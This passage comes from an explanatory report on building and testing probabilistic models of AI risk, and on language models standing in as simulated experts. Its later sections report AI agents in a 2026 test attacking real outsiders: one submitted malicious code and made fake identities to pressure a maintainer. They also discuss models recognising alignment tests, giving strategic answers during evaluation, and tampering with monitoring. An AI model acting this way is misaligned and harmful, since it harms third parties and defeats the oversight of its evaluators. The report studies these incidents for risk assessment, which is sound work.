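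Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against treating them as forecasts or using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation. They consider the models more useful for making comparisons and estimating the direction of changes. Even the direction is uncertain in some cases, because the interval is wide enough to include both an increase and a decrease.

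*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the method to cyberattacks and biological weapons to help set limits on risk, but finds too little evidence for a numerical limit on biological risk. It recommends basing limits for misuse on expected harm. But the laws it cites from California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by whether damage could exceed $1 billion, and expected harm alone doesn't show how likely such a large loss is. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 200 attacks that cost $500,000 each, or from a 10% chance each year of one $1 billion attack.

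### Whether the numbers have helped to locate disagreement

A main reason the team published detailed numbers was to let experts pinpoint where they disagree. The panel did this to some extent when its discussion of ransom payments led to the narrower question of whether hacking ability carries over to negotiation. There is less evidence that outside critics have done the same. The most detailed criticism in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* comes from a reader called Fabien, who disputes the model's structure rather than any particular estimate.

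Fabien argues that the model leaves out how people react. If attacks become more profitable, criminals will make more of them, and if losses grow, companies will improve their defences. In the made-up example with $100 million of yearly damage, if AI doubles the probability of success from 5% to 10%, the model gives $200 million. If the higher profits also attract 50% more attempts, the damage is $300 million. If better defences then bring the probability of success back to 5%, the damage falls to $150 million. Two experts who agree on every entry in the original table could therefore give damage estimates that differ by a factor of two because they expect different reactions.

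Fabien would prefer to ask experts directly about total damage, since they can take such reactions into account, and to use narrower estimates only as background. The team answered that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They also cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but admitted that combining the parts in a simplified model might cancel the benefit.

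Fabien replied that easier agreement is a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on all the parts but not on the total, they disagree about the model, which the organisers chose. The team suspects that experts who estimate only the total may be imagining different scenarios. It hopes to ask both kinds of question in future and use the answers about totals to check the model. This would be a good test, because a large gap between the experts' totals and the model's would show that the model is missing an arrow or that an expert's estimates are inconsistent.

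The exchange partly supports the case for explicit models. Fabien could say exactly which relationships were missing, which would have been harder if the paper had given only an estimate of total damage. But neither side proposed a different value for any entry. Outsiders could also examine little of the modelling at first, because the paper included the full baseline for only one scenario and the team planned to release all nine models later.

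### Comparing the estimates with events

The study's "current" AI is now more than a year old. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic tested it on, and OpenAI's best agent had found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. The BountyBench results did not cover the newest models even at that time. AI systems have since become much better at hacking, so anyone using the networks today should enter new scores instead of relying on the published results for current AI.

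Both scores have to be up to date, because the human experts' damage estimates depend much more on BountyBench than on Cybench. A model that solves every Cybench task could still be weak at finding real flaws. Once a model solves every task in both benchmarks, the network can't distinguish it from a stronger successor. Fabien doubts that anyone can learn much about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview from benchmark scores. Anthropic restricted access to that model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The team agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation, and is working to add more realistic tests and incident data.

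When it published the summary, the team had not yet compared its estimates with real incidents. A prediction of ten times the damage is harder to test than Murray and colleagues suggest, because the estimates assume that all attackers have full access to AI and that defences stay the same. If only 10% of attackers use AI to full effect, a tenfold increase for them raises total damage by a factor of only

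0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

If defenders also halve the success rate of all attacks, total damage falls slightly below the baseline. An analyst therefore needs to know how many attackers use AI and how defences have changed before concluding that the tenfold estimate was wrong. The analyst would also need loss statistics that separate small-company ransomware from other attacks, but Barrett and colleagues found that published figures for the same quantity often differ widely.

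Rarer, more conspicuous attacks would be easier to recognise. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading attacks on the scale of WannaCry and NotPetya, which disrupted organisations around the world in 2017. It treats attackers' capability and willingness as separate parts of the risk, whereas SaferAI's number of attackers combines the two. However, a year without such a worm would be weak evidence, because if the annual probability of one were 20%, there would still be an 80% chance of seeing none.

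## Using language models in place of experts

In SaferAI's cyber study, a single scenario required about 50 estimates from each human expert. Nine experts covering nine such scenarios would have had to give about 4,000 estimates per round. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. An AI risk model that took years to complete would be out of date by the time it was finished. Few people also know enough about both AI and ransomware gangs to provide the estimates.

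A large language model can answer such questions in minutes. Researchers have used these models to extract networks from written arguments, propose priors and simulate panels of experts. A model that gives estimates in the role of an expert is called an *LLM-simulated expert*.

### Turning written arguments into networks

The MTAIR team mapped the AI risk debate by hand. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to automate this kind of work with AMTAIR, a prototype developed for a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth. AMTAIR turns a document into a network in four steps.

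1. A language model lists the document's main claims and which of them influence which.
2. The program writes a question for each table entry, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI systems seek power.
3. The language model looks for the answers in the document. It copies stated probabilities and converts words such as "likely" into numbers.
4. The program fills in the missing entries and draws the network.

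Because the arrows come before the numbers, a person can correct the diagram before the model starts on the tables.

Meyer had two people with experience of formal logic do the same job by hand, on a paper about how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. They each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. According to the thesis chapter on AMTAIR, the two people drew nearly the same diagram, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. For example, a reader could reasonably take the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean anything from 40% to 70%. In the four-event network, raising the probability of a misaligned deployment under pressure from 40% to 70% would raise the probability of severe harm from 5.25% to 9%.

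This check is better evidence of how well two people agree than of how well the program works. Meyer reports that AMTAIR found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's report and that its probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but gives no scores and leaves full validation to future work. Some of the numbers look doubtful. In one demonstration, the statement that people "usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains became a probability of 1%. A policy analysis example gives a 70% probability that developers deploy a misaligned system and attributes it to Carlsmith, but it is not one of the six probabilities in his argument.

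Missing entries are a bigger problem. AMTAIR fills them by maximum entropy, which means 50% for a yes-or-no event if the document contains no other clue. Suppose an author describes the four-event network but gives no probabilities for severe harm, perhaps because it seems obvious that harm requires both failures. Entering 50% in all four rows of that table raises the probability of severe harm from 5.25% to 50%, although Meyer calls these estimates conservative. An analyst who uses such a tool needs to know which numbers the author stated, which the model inferred from the author's wording, and which the program filled in by default.

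### Filling in tables from general knowledge

Language models can also propose numbers that no document contains. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested this on 80 published networks from fields such as medicine and finance. They gave each model the diagram and descriptions of the nodes, and asked for every row of every probability table. They measured the distance between the answers and the published tables with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used to score cruxes.

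GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all came closer to the published tables than a baseline that gives every state the same probability. Asking about one state at a time, and rescaling the answers to add up to 100%, usually worked better than asking for a whole row of a table at once. When the researchers swapped the names of the events at random, the answers were only slightly better than random numbers, so the original answers had depended on the content of the questions.

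The answers were more useful in combination with data. Nafar and colleagues treated each answer as a set of imaginary observations, like the beta priors described earlier, and added real ones. A model's prior with 3 real samples gave better tables than 30 samples alone, although with 10,000 samples the data did best without any help. The team also used nine datasets to test whether better tables lead to better classifications. These are the average scores for GPT-4o's priors on one type of network, on a scale from 0 to 1:

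| Training data | Data alone | Data with the model's priors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 20 samples | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Full training set | 0.71 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's tables scored 0.57 without any data, not much more than the 0.50 for random guessing. The models did not consistently beat the baselines either on a network for predicting industrial dust explosions, the kind of rare accident that most resembles an AI catastrophe. But this was only one network, and its nodes had unusually many states. Nafar and colleagues recommend treating the models' answers as strong initial estimates in high-stakes settings, since beating equal probabilities is a weak test.

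These models are now about two years old, but newer, more capable models may not give better probabilities. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did worse than comparable models that don't. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, however, the only model without extended reasoning had the largest errors. An analyst should test the model they plan to use on questions with known answers instead of relying on its reputation.

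### Priors for small datasets

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, used language models to propose priors for a simpler kind of model that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. They worded each task in 100 ways, asked each time for a best guess and a standard deviation for every weight, and mixed the 100 answers into one prior. On one artificial and five clinical datasets, they compared the resulting predictions with those from an uninformative prior centred on zero.

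The most convincing test used private records that the language models could not have seen in training. The task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. With the language model's priors, about 15 labelled examples were enough to reach the accuracy that otherwise took another 220 days of data collection. Experts could also shift the priors by stating what they knew in ordinary language, for instance that people with an infection use the bathroom more often.

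However, when Capstick and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make the predictions itself, the weights implied by its predictions differed from the priors it had given. Its stated probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to how it would reason about a particular case.

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, obtained less encouraging results. They asked language models the questions that an earlier study had asked six psychologists about the typical size of effects and correlations in their fields. The language models' priors for correlations had little in common with the psychologists'. In another test, the language models gave priors for December weather in 25 cities. Many of these priors fit the records so poorly that a simple statistical model did better with only two observations, the minimum it needed.

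The models also differed greatly in confidence, which depended more on the model than on the subject. One sometimes gave beta priors equivalent to more than 1,000 observations. Someone who held a 20% prior that firmly and then saw no events in 100 trials would lower it only to about 18%. Analysts should therefore ask a model for its probability but set the weight themselves, based on how well the model has done on similar questions.

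### Simulated panels

SaferAI's team created its simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different skills. The team used only one round of answers because a second, in which the simulated experts could take account of one another's answers, made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

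For ransomware against a small company, the team could compare these answers with those of the nine human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

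These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were all 70% lower than the humans', their estimate of yearly damage would be only 2.7% of the humans' figure. Even a 6% underestimate of each step's probability would make the estimated chance of success 39% too low for an eight-step attack. In the full model, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The team therefore warns that its totals for the eight scenarios without human experts may be too low.

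The simulated experts also varied less among themselves, and sometimes estimated lower uplift for an AI that could solve a harder task. This should not happen, because they were told that such an AI could solve all the easier tasks too. They may have reacted to how closely each task resembled the attack step. The team may also have ranked the tasks wrongly, or the humans may have given steadily rising answers because they saw all the tasks at once.

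Quarks and colleagues, from the same project, earlier found that simulated experts tended to agree with the more conservative humans. Jackson and colleagues describe the simulated experts' estimates as internally coherent and pointing in a plausible direction, but not yet shown to be accurate. The human baseline is also uncertain, because groups of human experts disagree on these questions.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They showed the panels the results of various AI agents on three hacking benchmarks and asked them to predict the success rate of one more agent. Panels based on the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while averaging the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. However, the panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80%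 of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the panel had to predict the result of an agent better than all those it had seen. This suggests that estimates about future AI systems may be less accurate, because those systems are likely to be better than any in the data.

The two researchers also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with their own panels and again found a systematic gap between human and model estimates. They read the panelists' reasons and traced the gap to one question, which was ambiguous about what to assume. With clearer wording, the panels' estimates became consistent. An analyst who finds such a gap should therefore check the question before deciding that either side is wrong.

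### What success at forecasting shows

Language models have become very good at predicting ordinary events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

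These results show that language models can make good probability judgements. But the questions resolved within months, so the bots' developers could learn from many previous rounds, and recent news often contained useful clues. Nobody has had such feedback on forecasts of a permanent loss of control over AI.

Many entries in a risk network would also remain uncertain after the event. Lorenz and Fritz point out that entries such as the probability of a certain kind of attacker succeeding against a certain kind of target are rates under stated assumptions. A single successful attack is compatible with a rate of 5% or 50%.

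Human forecasters have the same problem. Accuracy on short-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. The tie in 2026 therefore removes one reason for preferring human forecasters to models, but doesn't show that either can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

Subject experts can be badly wrong too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match top virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 could already do so. So agreement with human experts is a weak test of a simulated panel, especially on questions about the speed of AI progress.

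The forecasting record is most relevant to nodes that resemble contest questions. A bot could reasonably estimate whether a new model will pass a given benchmark by next summer. The record is much less relevant to whether passing the benchmark would enable a takeover, so the analyst should put these two questions in separate nodes.

### Copies, memories and conflicts of interest

One objection to simulated panels is that five personas of the same model are not five independent experts. If *n* estimates have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

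*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth 1.2 experts, and a thousand are worth 1.25. The low variation in SaferAI's simulated panel is therefore little reason for confidence.

Human experts also share sources and mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, five experts are worth 2.3 independent ones. Selby and colleagues found that asking models to act as experts in different branches of psychology made no noticeable difference, although researchers hope such personas add variety. The study found larger differences between models, so using models from several developers probably helps more. But those models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

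Another objection is that a model may only be reproducing published estimates from its training data. A model that gives about 5% for an AI catastrophe may be repeating Carlsmith's estimate, and an analyst who averages the two would count that estimate twice. This concern has some support. When Selby and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 single rows from 11 datasets, without column names, it identified six of the datasets. Nafar and colleagues can't rule out that the published networks were in their models' training data.

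Memorization does not explain all the good results, because Capstick and colleagues used private records and two of Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks appeared after the leading models' training data ended. But arguments about AI catastrophe have been public for years, so a model may repeat estimates from its training data. An analyst can test for this by changing the deadline or the definition of harm and checking whether the model's answer changes sensibly. If the model gives 5% for both 2035 and 2070, it is probably repeating a number it has seen. Even a sensible change doesn't prove that the original estimate was independent of the training data.

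The most serious objection is that the AI system being assessed may also be making the assessment. SaferAI's study came close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the level of "current AI" on one of the two benchmarks, and the same model played all the simulated experts who estimated how much such an AI would help attackers. The study contains no evidence that the model deliberately gave low answers, and the ambiguous question may explain part of the gap. But Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when people are evaluating them and give biased or strategic answers.

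Such a bias could be hard to notice because experts often differ by more than 20% on a single risk factor. Yet if a system lowered each of SaferAI's four factors by 20%, the estimated total damage would fall by 59%. For some nodes, the system's answer provides no evidence. Suppose an analyst asks a new system whether it is misaligned, and both aligned and misaligned systems would say no 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "no" would leave a 40% prior probability of misalignment unchanged.

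Companies' safety staff can also have conflicts of interest, so circularity alone does not rule out using models. Analysts can use a model from another developer and ask it about two systems with the same test results but different names. A consistent difference in the answers would be a warning sign. Analysts can also plant errors in the tables to see whether the model reports them. None of these checks would reliably expose a system that behaves well during tests but misleads people when it matters. People should therefore make the final judgement on nodes about a system's own alignment, using evidence that the system can't control.

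Policymakers may distrust even accurate automated estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining these estimates with human oversight, partly because human experts have an institutional legitimacy that models lack. At the least, a named person should take responsibility for each important number. The record for the prior should include the model's version, the exact question and that person's reason for accepting the answer.

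### Where model estimates are useful

Language models are well suited to writing a first draft of a large network. The draft lets the analyst see early which nodes lack a clear definition and which tables seem to matter most, then reserve the human experts for those. The analyst should not rely on the draft alone to make this choice, because a model that underestimates the number of attackers could make an important table look unimportant.

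Models can also help check whether an expert's answers are consistent. The analyst can use a model to pose the reversed questions described earlier, compare hundreds of related rows, and look for answers that fall when they should rise. The simulated experts also made this last mistake, so ordinary software should do the arithmetic. A trial run with a simulated panel can reveal ambiguous wording before the analyst pays human experts.

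Language models are also useful for repeating a study. Lorenz and Fritz reran an expert study of sea-level rise with observations published after the original panel had finished. An analyst can also remove one piece of evidence at a time to see which pieces the estimates depend on. This would be impractical with human experts, who can't forget what they have read.

Finally, a model can give reasons why an expert's estimate might be too high or too low. Experts should write down their own numbers before they see the model's, because they may otherwise anchor on its draft. If they then change their minds, they should record which argument persuaded them, so that a later reader can check whether it contained new evidence.

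## Testing the network and updating it

Every number in a network could be wrong, but some errors matter far more than others. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst looks for the important ones by changing inputs and recalculating the result. The four-event network gives severe harm a probability of 10% with competitive pressure and 0.5% without it, so

P(H) = 0.005 + 0.095 × P(R).

If P(R) moves from 20% to 80%, P(H) moves from 2.4% to 8.1%. These are the results for seven table entries, over made-up ranges that an expert might consider plausible:

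| Table entry | Current value | Range tried | Probability of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 20–80% | 2.4–8.1% |
| D with R | 40% | 20–60% | 2.8–7.8% |
| D without R | 10% | 5–20% | 5.1–5.5% |
| S with R | 50% | 30–70% | 3.3–7.3% |
| S without R | 10% | 5–20% | 5.1–5.5% |
| H with both D and S | 50% | 25–75% | 2.6–7.9% |
| H with neither D nor S | 0% | 0–5% | 5.3–8.0% |

A factor-of-two error in either entry for developers without pressure hardly matters. The last row is easy to overlook when testing entries by halving and doubling them, because this leaves a zero unchanged.

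### Straight lines, curves and joint errors

P(H) changes linearly as one table entry changes. It is a sum over all the ways severe harm can occur, and the probability of each way is a product of factors, one from each table. The entry being tested, *x*, appears at most once in each product, as *x* or 1 − *x*, so the sum never contains *x*².

A posterior is one such sum divided by another. For example, the probability that a developer was under pressure, given that it deployed a misaligned system, is

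P(R | D) = 0.4 × P(R) / (0.1 + 0.3 × P(R)).

Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, prove the general rule that a posterior depends on a single entry *x* as

(α*x* + β) / (γ*x* + δ),

where the Greek letters are constants. This is usually a curve, so its slope at the current value can mislead. Suppose an analyst starts with P(R) at 90%, which makes P(R | D) 97%. The slope there is only 0.29, which suggests that lowering P(R) to 10% would reduce the posterior to 74%. In fact it falls to 31%. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) offers a way to find entries like this, which look unimportant for small changes but matter for large ones.

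Changing one entry at a time also misses errors that compound. According to *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015), when several entries change together the result is *multilinear*, meaning it can contain products of different entries. Raising the probability of D without pressure from 10% to 50% adds one percentage point to P(H), and so does raising the probability of S without pressure to 50%. Raising both adds six points. P(H) is 0.35% with all seven entries in the table at their favourable ends and 27% with all of them at their unfavourable ends, and no single row of the table comes close to either figure.

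In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) treat all the uncertain entries as random at once and divide the variance of the result among them. An entry's *variance component* is the share that comes from that entry alone. Its *total index* also includes the share that comes from its interactions with other entries. Suppose harm requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Each step alone accounts for 42% of the variance of their product. The remaining 15% comes from their interaction, so each total index is 58%.

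In a network of survey answers about the pandemic, the rank correlations between these measures and the slopes from a one-at-a-time test were only about 0.5. One entry had the second-highest slope of the 55 examined but almost no influence on the variance. The method assumes, however, that the entries' errors are independent, so an analyst who suspects one expert of being too optimistic throughout should also vary that expert's entries together.

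### Adding and removing arrows

An analyst can test the diagram in the same way, ideally without contradicting what the experts have already said. For example, removing the arrow from R to S means giving safeguards the same 30% probability of failure with and without pressure. Adding an arrow from D to S, to represent a misaligned system tampering with its monitoring, means splitting the 50% probability of failure under pressure into 80% and 30%, as before. The analyst can then recalculate the benefit of the two measures considered earlier, which were monitoring that halves the probability of safeguard failure and an agreement that lowers P(R) to 30%.

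| Diagram | Neither measure | Better monitoring | Agreement with competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the arrow from R to S | 3.75% | 1.88% | 2.85% |
| Original | 5.25% | 2.63% | 3.35% |
| With an arrow from D to S | 8.25% | 4.13% | 5.15% |

The probability of harm more than doubles from the first diagram to the last, but monitoring is the better measure in all three. This ranking assumes that better monitoring works equally well against a system that tampers with it, an assumption that none of the arrows represents. If better monitoring only reduces the 80% to 70%, the probability of severe harm with it is 7.1%, and the agreement becomes the better choice. The analyst should therefore vary the assumed effect of each measure as well as the arrows.

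### Which input is worth studying

An input can strongly affect the result and still not be worth researching. The *value of information* is how much learning something would improve a decision on average, so it is zero if no answer would change the decision.

Suppose better monitoring costs $30 million and halves P(H), and severe harm would cost $1 billion. With P(H) at 5.25%, the monitoring saves an average of about $26 million, so a developer who only wants to minimise expected costs doesn't buy it. But P(R) might equally well be 20% or 80%, and a study could determine which.

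1. If P(R) is 20%, monitoring saves $12 million, and the developer still doesn't buy it.
2. If P(R) is 80%, monitoring saves $40.5 million, and buying it leaves the developer $10.5 million better off.
3. Each answer has a probability of 50%, so the study is worth up to 0.5 × $10.5 million = $5.25 million.

A study of misaligned deployments without pressure would be worth nothing to this developer, because monitoring saves only $27.5 million even at the top of that entry's range. If the monitoring cost $10 million, the study of P(R) would be worth nothing either, because the developer would buy the monitoring whether P(R) was 20% or 80%.

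Real studies are less reliable. If this study pointed to the right answer 80% of the time, a result of "80%" would raise the expected saving to $34.8 million, $4.8 million more than the monitoring costs. The study would give that result half the time, so it would be worth $2.4 million, minus the cost of any delay. Unlike crux scores, which measure how far an answer would move people's beliefs, this calculation counts only changes in belief that change what somebody does.

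### Nobody can score the total

None of these tests checks the network against real outcomes. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. In their September 2026 report on the workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe a dilemma that the participants did not resolve. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without observing the outcomes that the model is meant to help prevent.

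Counting years without a catastrophe is also a slow way to test the networks. Suppose the worried expert's 5.25% and the doubtful expert's 0.43% were probabilities for each year. If both experts started with a weight of 50%, a year without severe harm would shift the weights to 49% for the worried expert and 51% for the doubtful one. It would take about 60 years without severe harm to favour the doubtful expert by 20 to 1, and both networks would be long out of date by then.

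### Five kinds of validity

In their January 2026 white paper on cyber risk, Jackson and colleagues propose checking a network's structure and behaviour with tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They adapt five of the seven tests that Pitchforth and Mengersen published in 2013.

| Validity | Question about the network | Why a pass may mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Do its events and arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold? | AI may change how attacks unfold |
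| Face | Do experts agree that it seems to measure what it should? | The experts may share a mistake |
| Content | Does it cover the whole risk? | Nobody has a complete list of routes to harm |
| Concurrent | Do its results agree with other measures, such as attack exercises? | The same exercises may have supplied its inputs |
| Predictive | Given earlier data, does it predict new incidents? | A network that always predicts attacks would pass |

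The first three tests compare the network with what people already believe, so they are best at finding omissions and misunderstandings. The last two compare it with measurements or events. For the predictive test, Jackson and colleagues suggest two hacking campaigns from 2025. In one, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group left 80–90% of its tactical work to AI. For a fair test, an analyst should also enter data from periods in which no such campaign occurred and see whether the network gives a lower probability.

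### Scoring the parts

Some nodes on the way to a catastrophe have observable outcomes. Suppose auditors examine 20 developers under competitive pressure and find that 4 have deployed a misaligned system. Before the audit, the worried expert gave each such developer a 40% probability of doing this, and the doubtful expert gave 4%.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so the doubtful expert, at 0.186, does slightly better than the worried expert, at 0.200. But the worried expert does better on the *logarithmic score*, which depends on how likely the audit result is under each forecast, because the result is 5.4 times as likely at the worried expert's 40% as at the doubtful expert's 4%. The observed rate of 20% is closer to 4% in percentage points, but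 it is five times 4% and half of 40%. Since a network multiplies its probabilities, the logarithmic score is usually the better choice.

Even a perfect score on this node would leave the others untested. An expert could be right about misaligned deployments and safeguards and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often the two together lead to severe harm.

*Uplift trials* test a single arrow in the network. Researchers randomly give some novices access to an AI model, set everyone the same hacking challenge, and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the data to the model, because afterwards the two would no longer be independent. If 10 of 50 novices succeed without AI and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the increase is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 38. That interval would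 rule out an estimate of 60 points but not one of 5. The trial can't measure how many criminals would use the AI or how defenders would respond.

These trials may become more important as AI spreads. The workshop report warns that real attacks carried out without AI will be increasingly hard to find, so recruited volunteers may provide the only reliable baseline.

In *back-testing*, the analyst enters data from an earlier year and compares the model's result with what happened next. This tests the whole model at once, but only for ordinary losses, and published figures for those often disagree. If two sources put a year's losses at $60 million and $240 million, models that predict $70 million and $200 million both look acceptable. Trackers of software vulnerabilities also rarely record whether attackers used AI. Finally, modellers who know the outcome may adjust their inputs to match it.

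When there isn't enough data for any of these tests, workshop participants suggested measuring a model's internal quality. If large changes in an input barely move the result, errors in that input matter less. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that these properties don't make a model accurate. A network that always gave 5%, whatever the inputs, would look perfectly robust even if 5% were wrong.

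### Several models of the same risk

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, and they call such a set an *ensemble*. The three diagrams in the table were a small ensemble that gave the same ranking but different totals. Different decisions may also need different models, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to be more cautious than a developer choosing between safeguards.

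Weather forecasters often combine models by *Bayesian model averaging*, which gives more weight to the models that have predicted better. Jackson and colleagues note that this has produced well-calibrated forecasts with narrower ranges than the unadjusted ensemble. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but for AI catastrophes the weights would hardly move from where the analysts set them, as the shift from 50% to 49% illustrates. The average would mostly reflect which models people had chosen to build, so analysts should publish each model's result alongside it.

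### Updating on a real incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack a simulated network when some of the agents began to target real people and organisations over the internet. In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and reports finding no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5.

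As an example of evidence about a model's behaviour, suppose a network has a node for whether an agent built on Mythos 5 attacks outsiders during a hard hacking task with open internet access. Before the test, an analyst put the probability of an attack at 2% per run and gave that estimate the weight of 50 imaginary runs, one of which included an attack. The probability after the test depends on what the analyst counts.

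| Method of counting | Updated probability |
|---|---|
| 9 bad runs out of 43 | 10.8% |
| 17 actions by Mythos 5, each counted as a bad run | 19.4% |
| 9 in 43, with the 43 runs worth 10 independent ones | 5.2% |

The second method is wrong because several actions came from the same run. The first method treats the runs as independent, but one agent left public messages that later agents found, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity. Some discount is therefore reasonable, though the equivalent of 10 runs is only a guess.

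AISI's conditions limit how far the analyst can apply this evidence. The agents had open internet access, nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and a faulty prompt sometimes made the task look impossible by the intended route. The evidence should shift a node about agents doing office work much less than one about agents in conditions like these.

The probabilities for the deployed safeguards node should hardly change. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the incident was about equally likely whether those filters work well or badly. Any change would have to come indirectly, for instance if the incident made competitive pressure seem more likely. The incident provides some evidence about other defences. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agent had acted, and a human reviewer stopped the code.

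Anthropic has said that its guardrails would have blocked other incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This is a developer's statement about its own product, not a test. If Anthropic would say this in 90% of cases where it was true and 60% of cases where it was false, the statement would raise the probability that it is true from 50% to only 60%.

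### One incident, many reports

By late October, an analyst could have read about the incident in AISI's report, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, in Anthropic's assessment and in a newspaper article. Suppose the analyst started with a 10% probability that Anthropic's newest models would attack outsiders in ordinary use, and considered such an incident four times as likely if this was true. The incident multiplies the odds by four:

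(0.1 / 0.9) × 4 = 0.44, which is a probability of 31%.

If the analyst multiplies by four again for each of the other three reports, the probability rises to 64%, 88% and finally 97%. But the Scientific American article repeats AISI's counts, so it adds almost nothing for someone who has read the original. A network can prevent this double counting if the incident has its own node, with an arrow to each report. Once the analyst is sure that the incident happened, another account of it leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

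Later publications can still contain new evidence. Anthropic replayed the test from a point before the attack on the software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. This suggests that a probability estimated for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to other models.

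AISI's follow-up makes the behaviour look less unusual. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also resumed the task, but in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to say that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Six of the seven models frequently continued the attack, although they said when asked separately that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When a further edit told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These results count against the reassuring explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked evidence that its target was real.

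The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Such suspicion makes a good result weaker evidence of alignment. In the earlier example, 60% of misaligned systems and 20% of the others failed a test, and a pass lowered the probability of misalignment from 40% to 25%. If half of the misaligned systems recognise the test and then fail only as often as the others, a pass lowers it only to 33%.

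Separate incidents can also share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet although it had been told that it had no access, so they are weaker evidence than four cases from unrelated tests would be. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding them again shouldn't count as four more incidents. The figure of 4 in 481 million isn't a usable rate either, because Claude had no opportunity to do anything similar in many of those transcripts.

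### Knowing when to update

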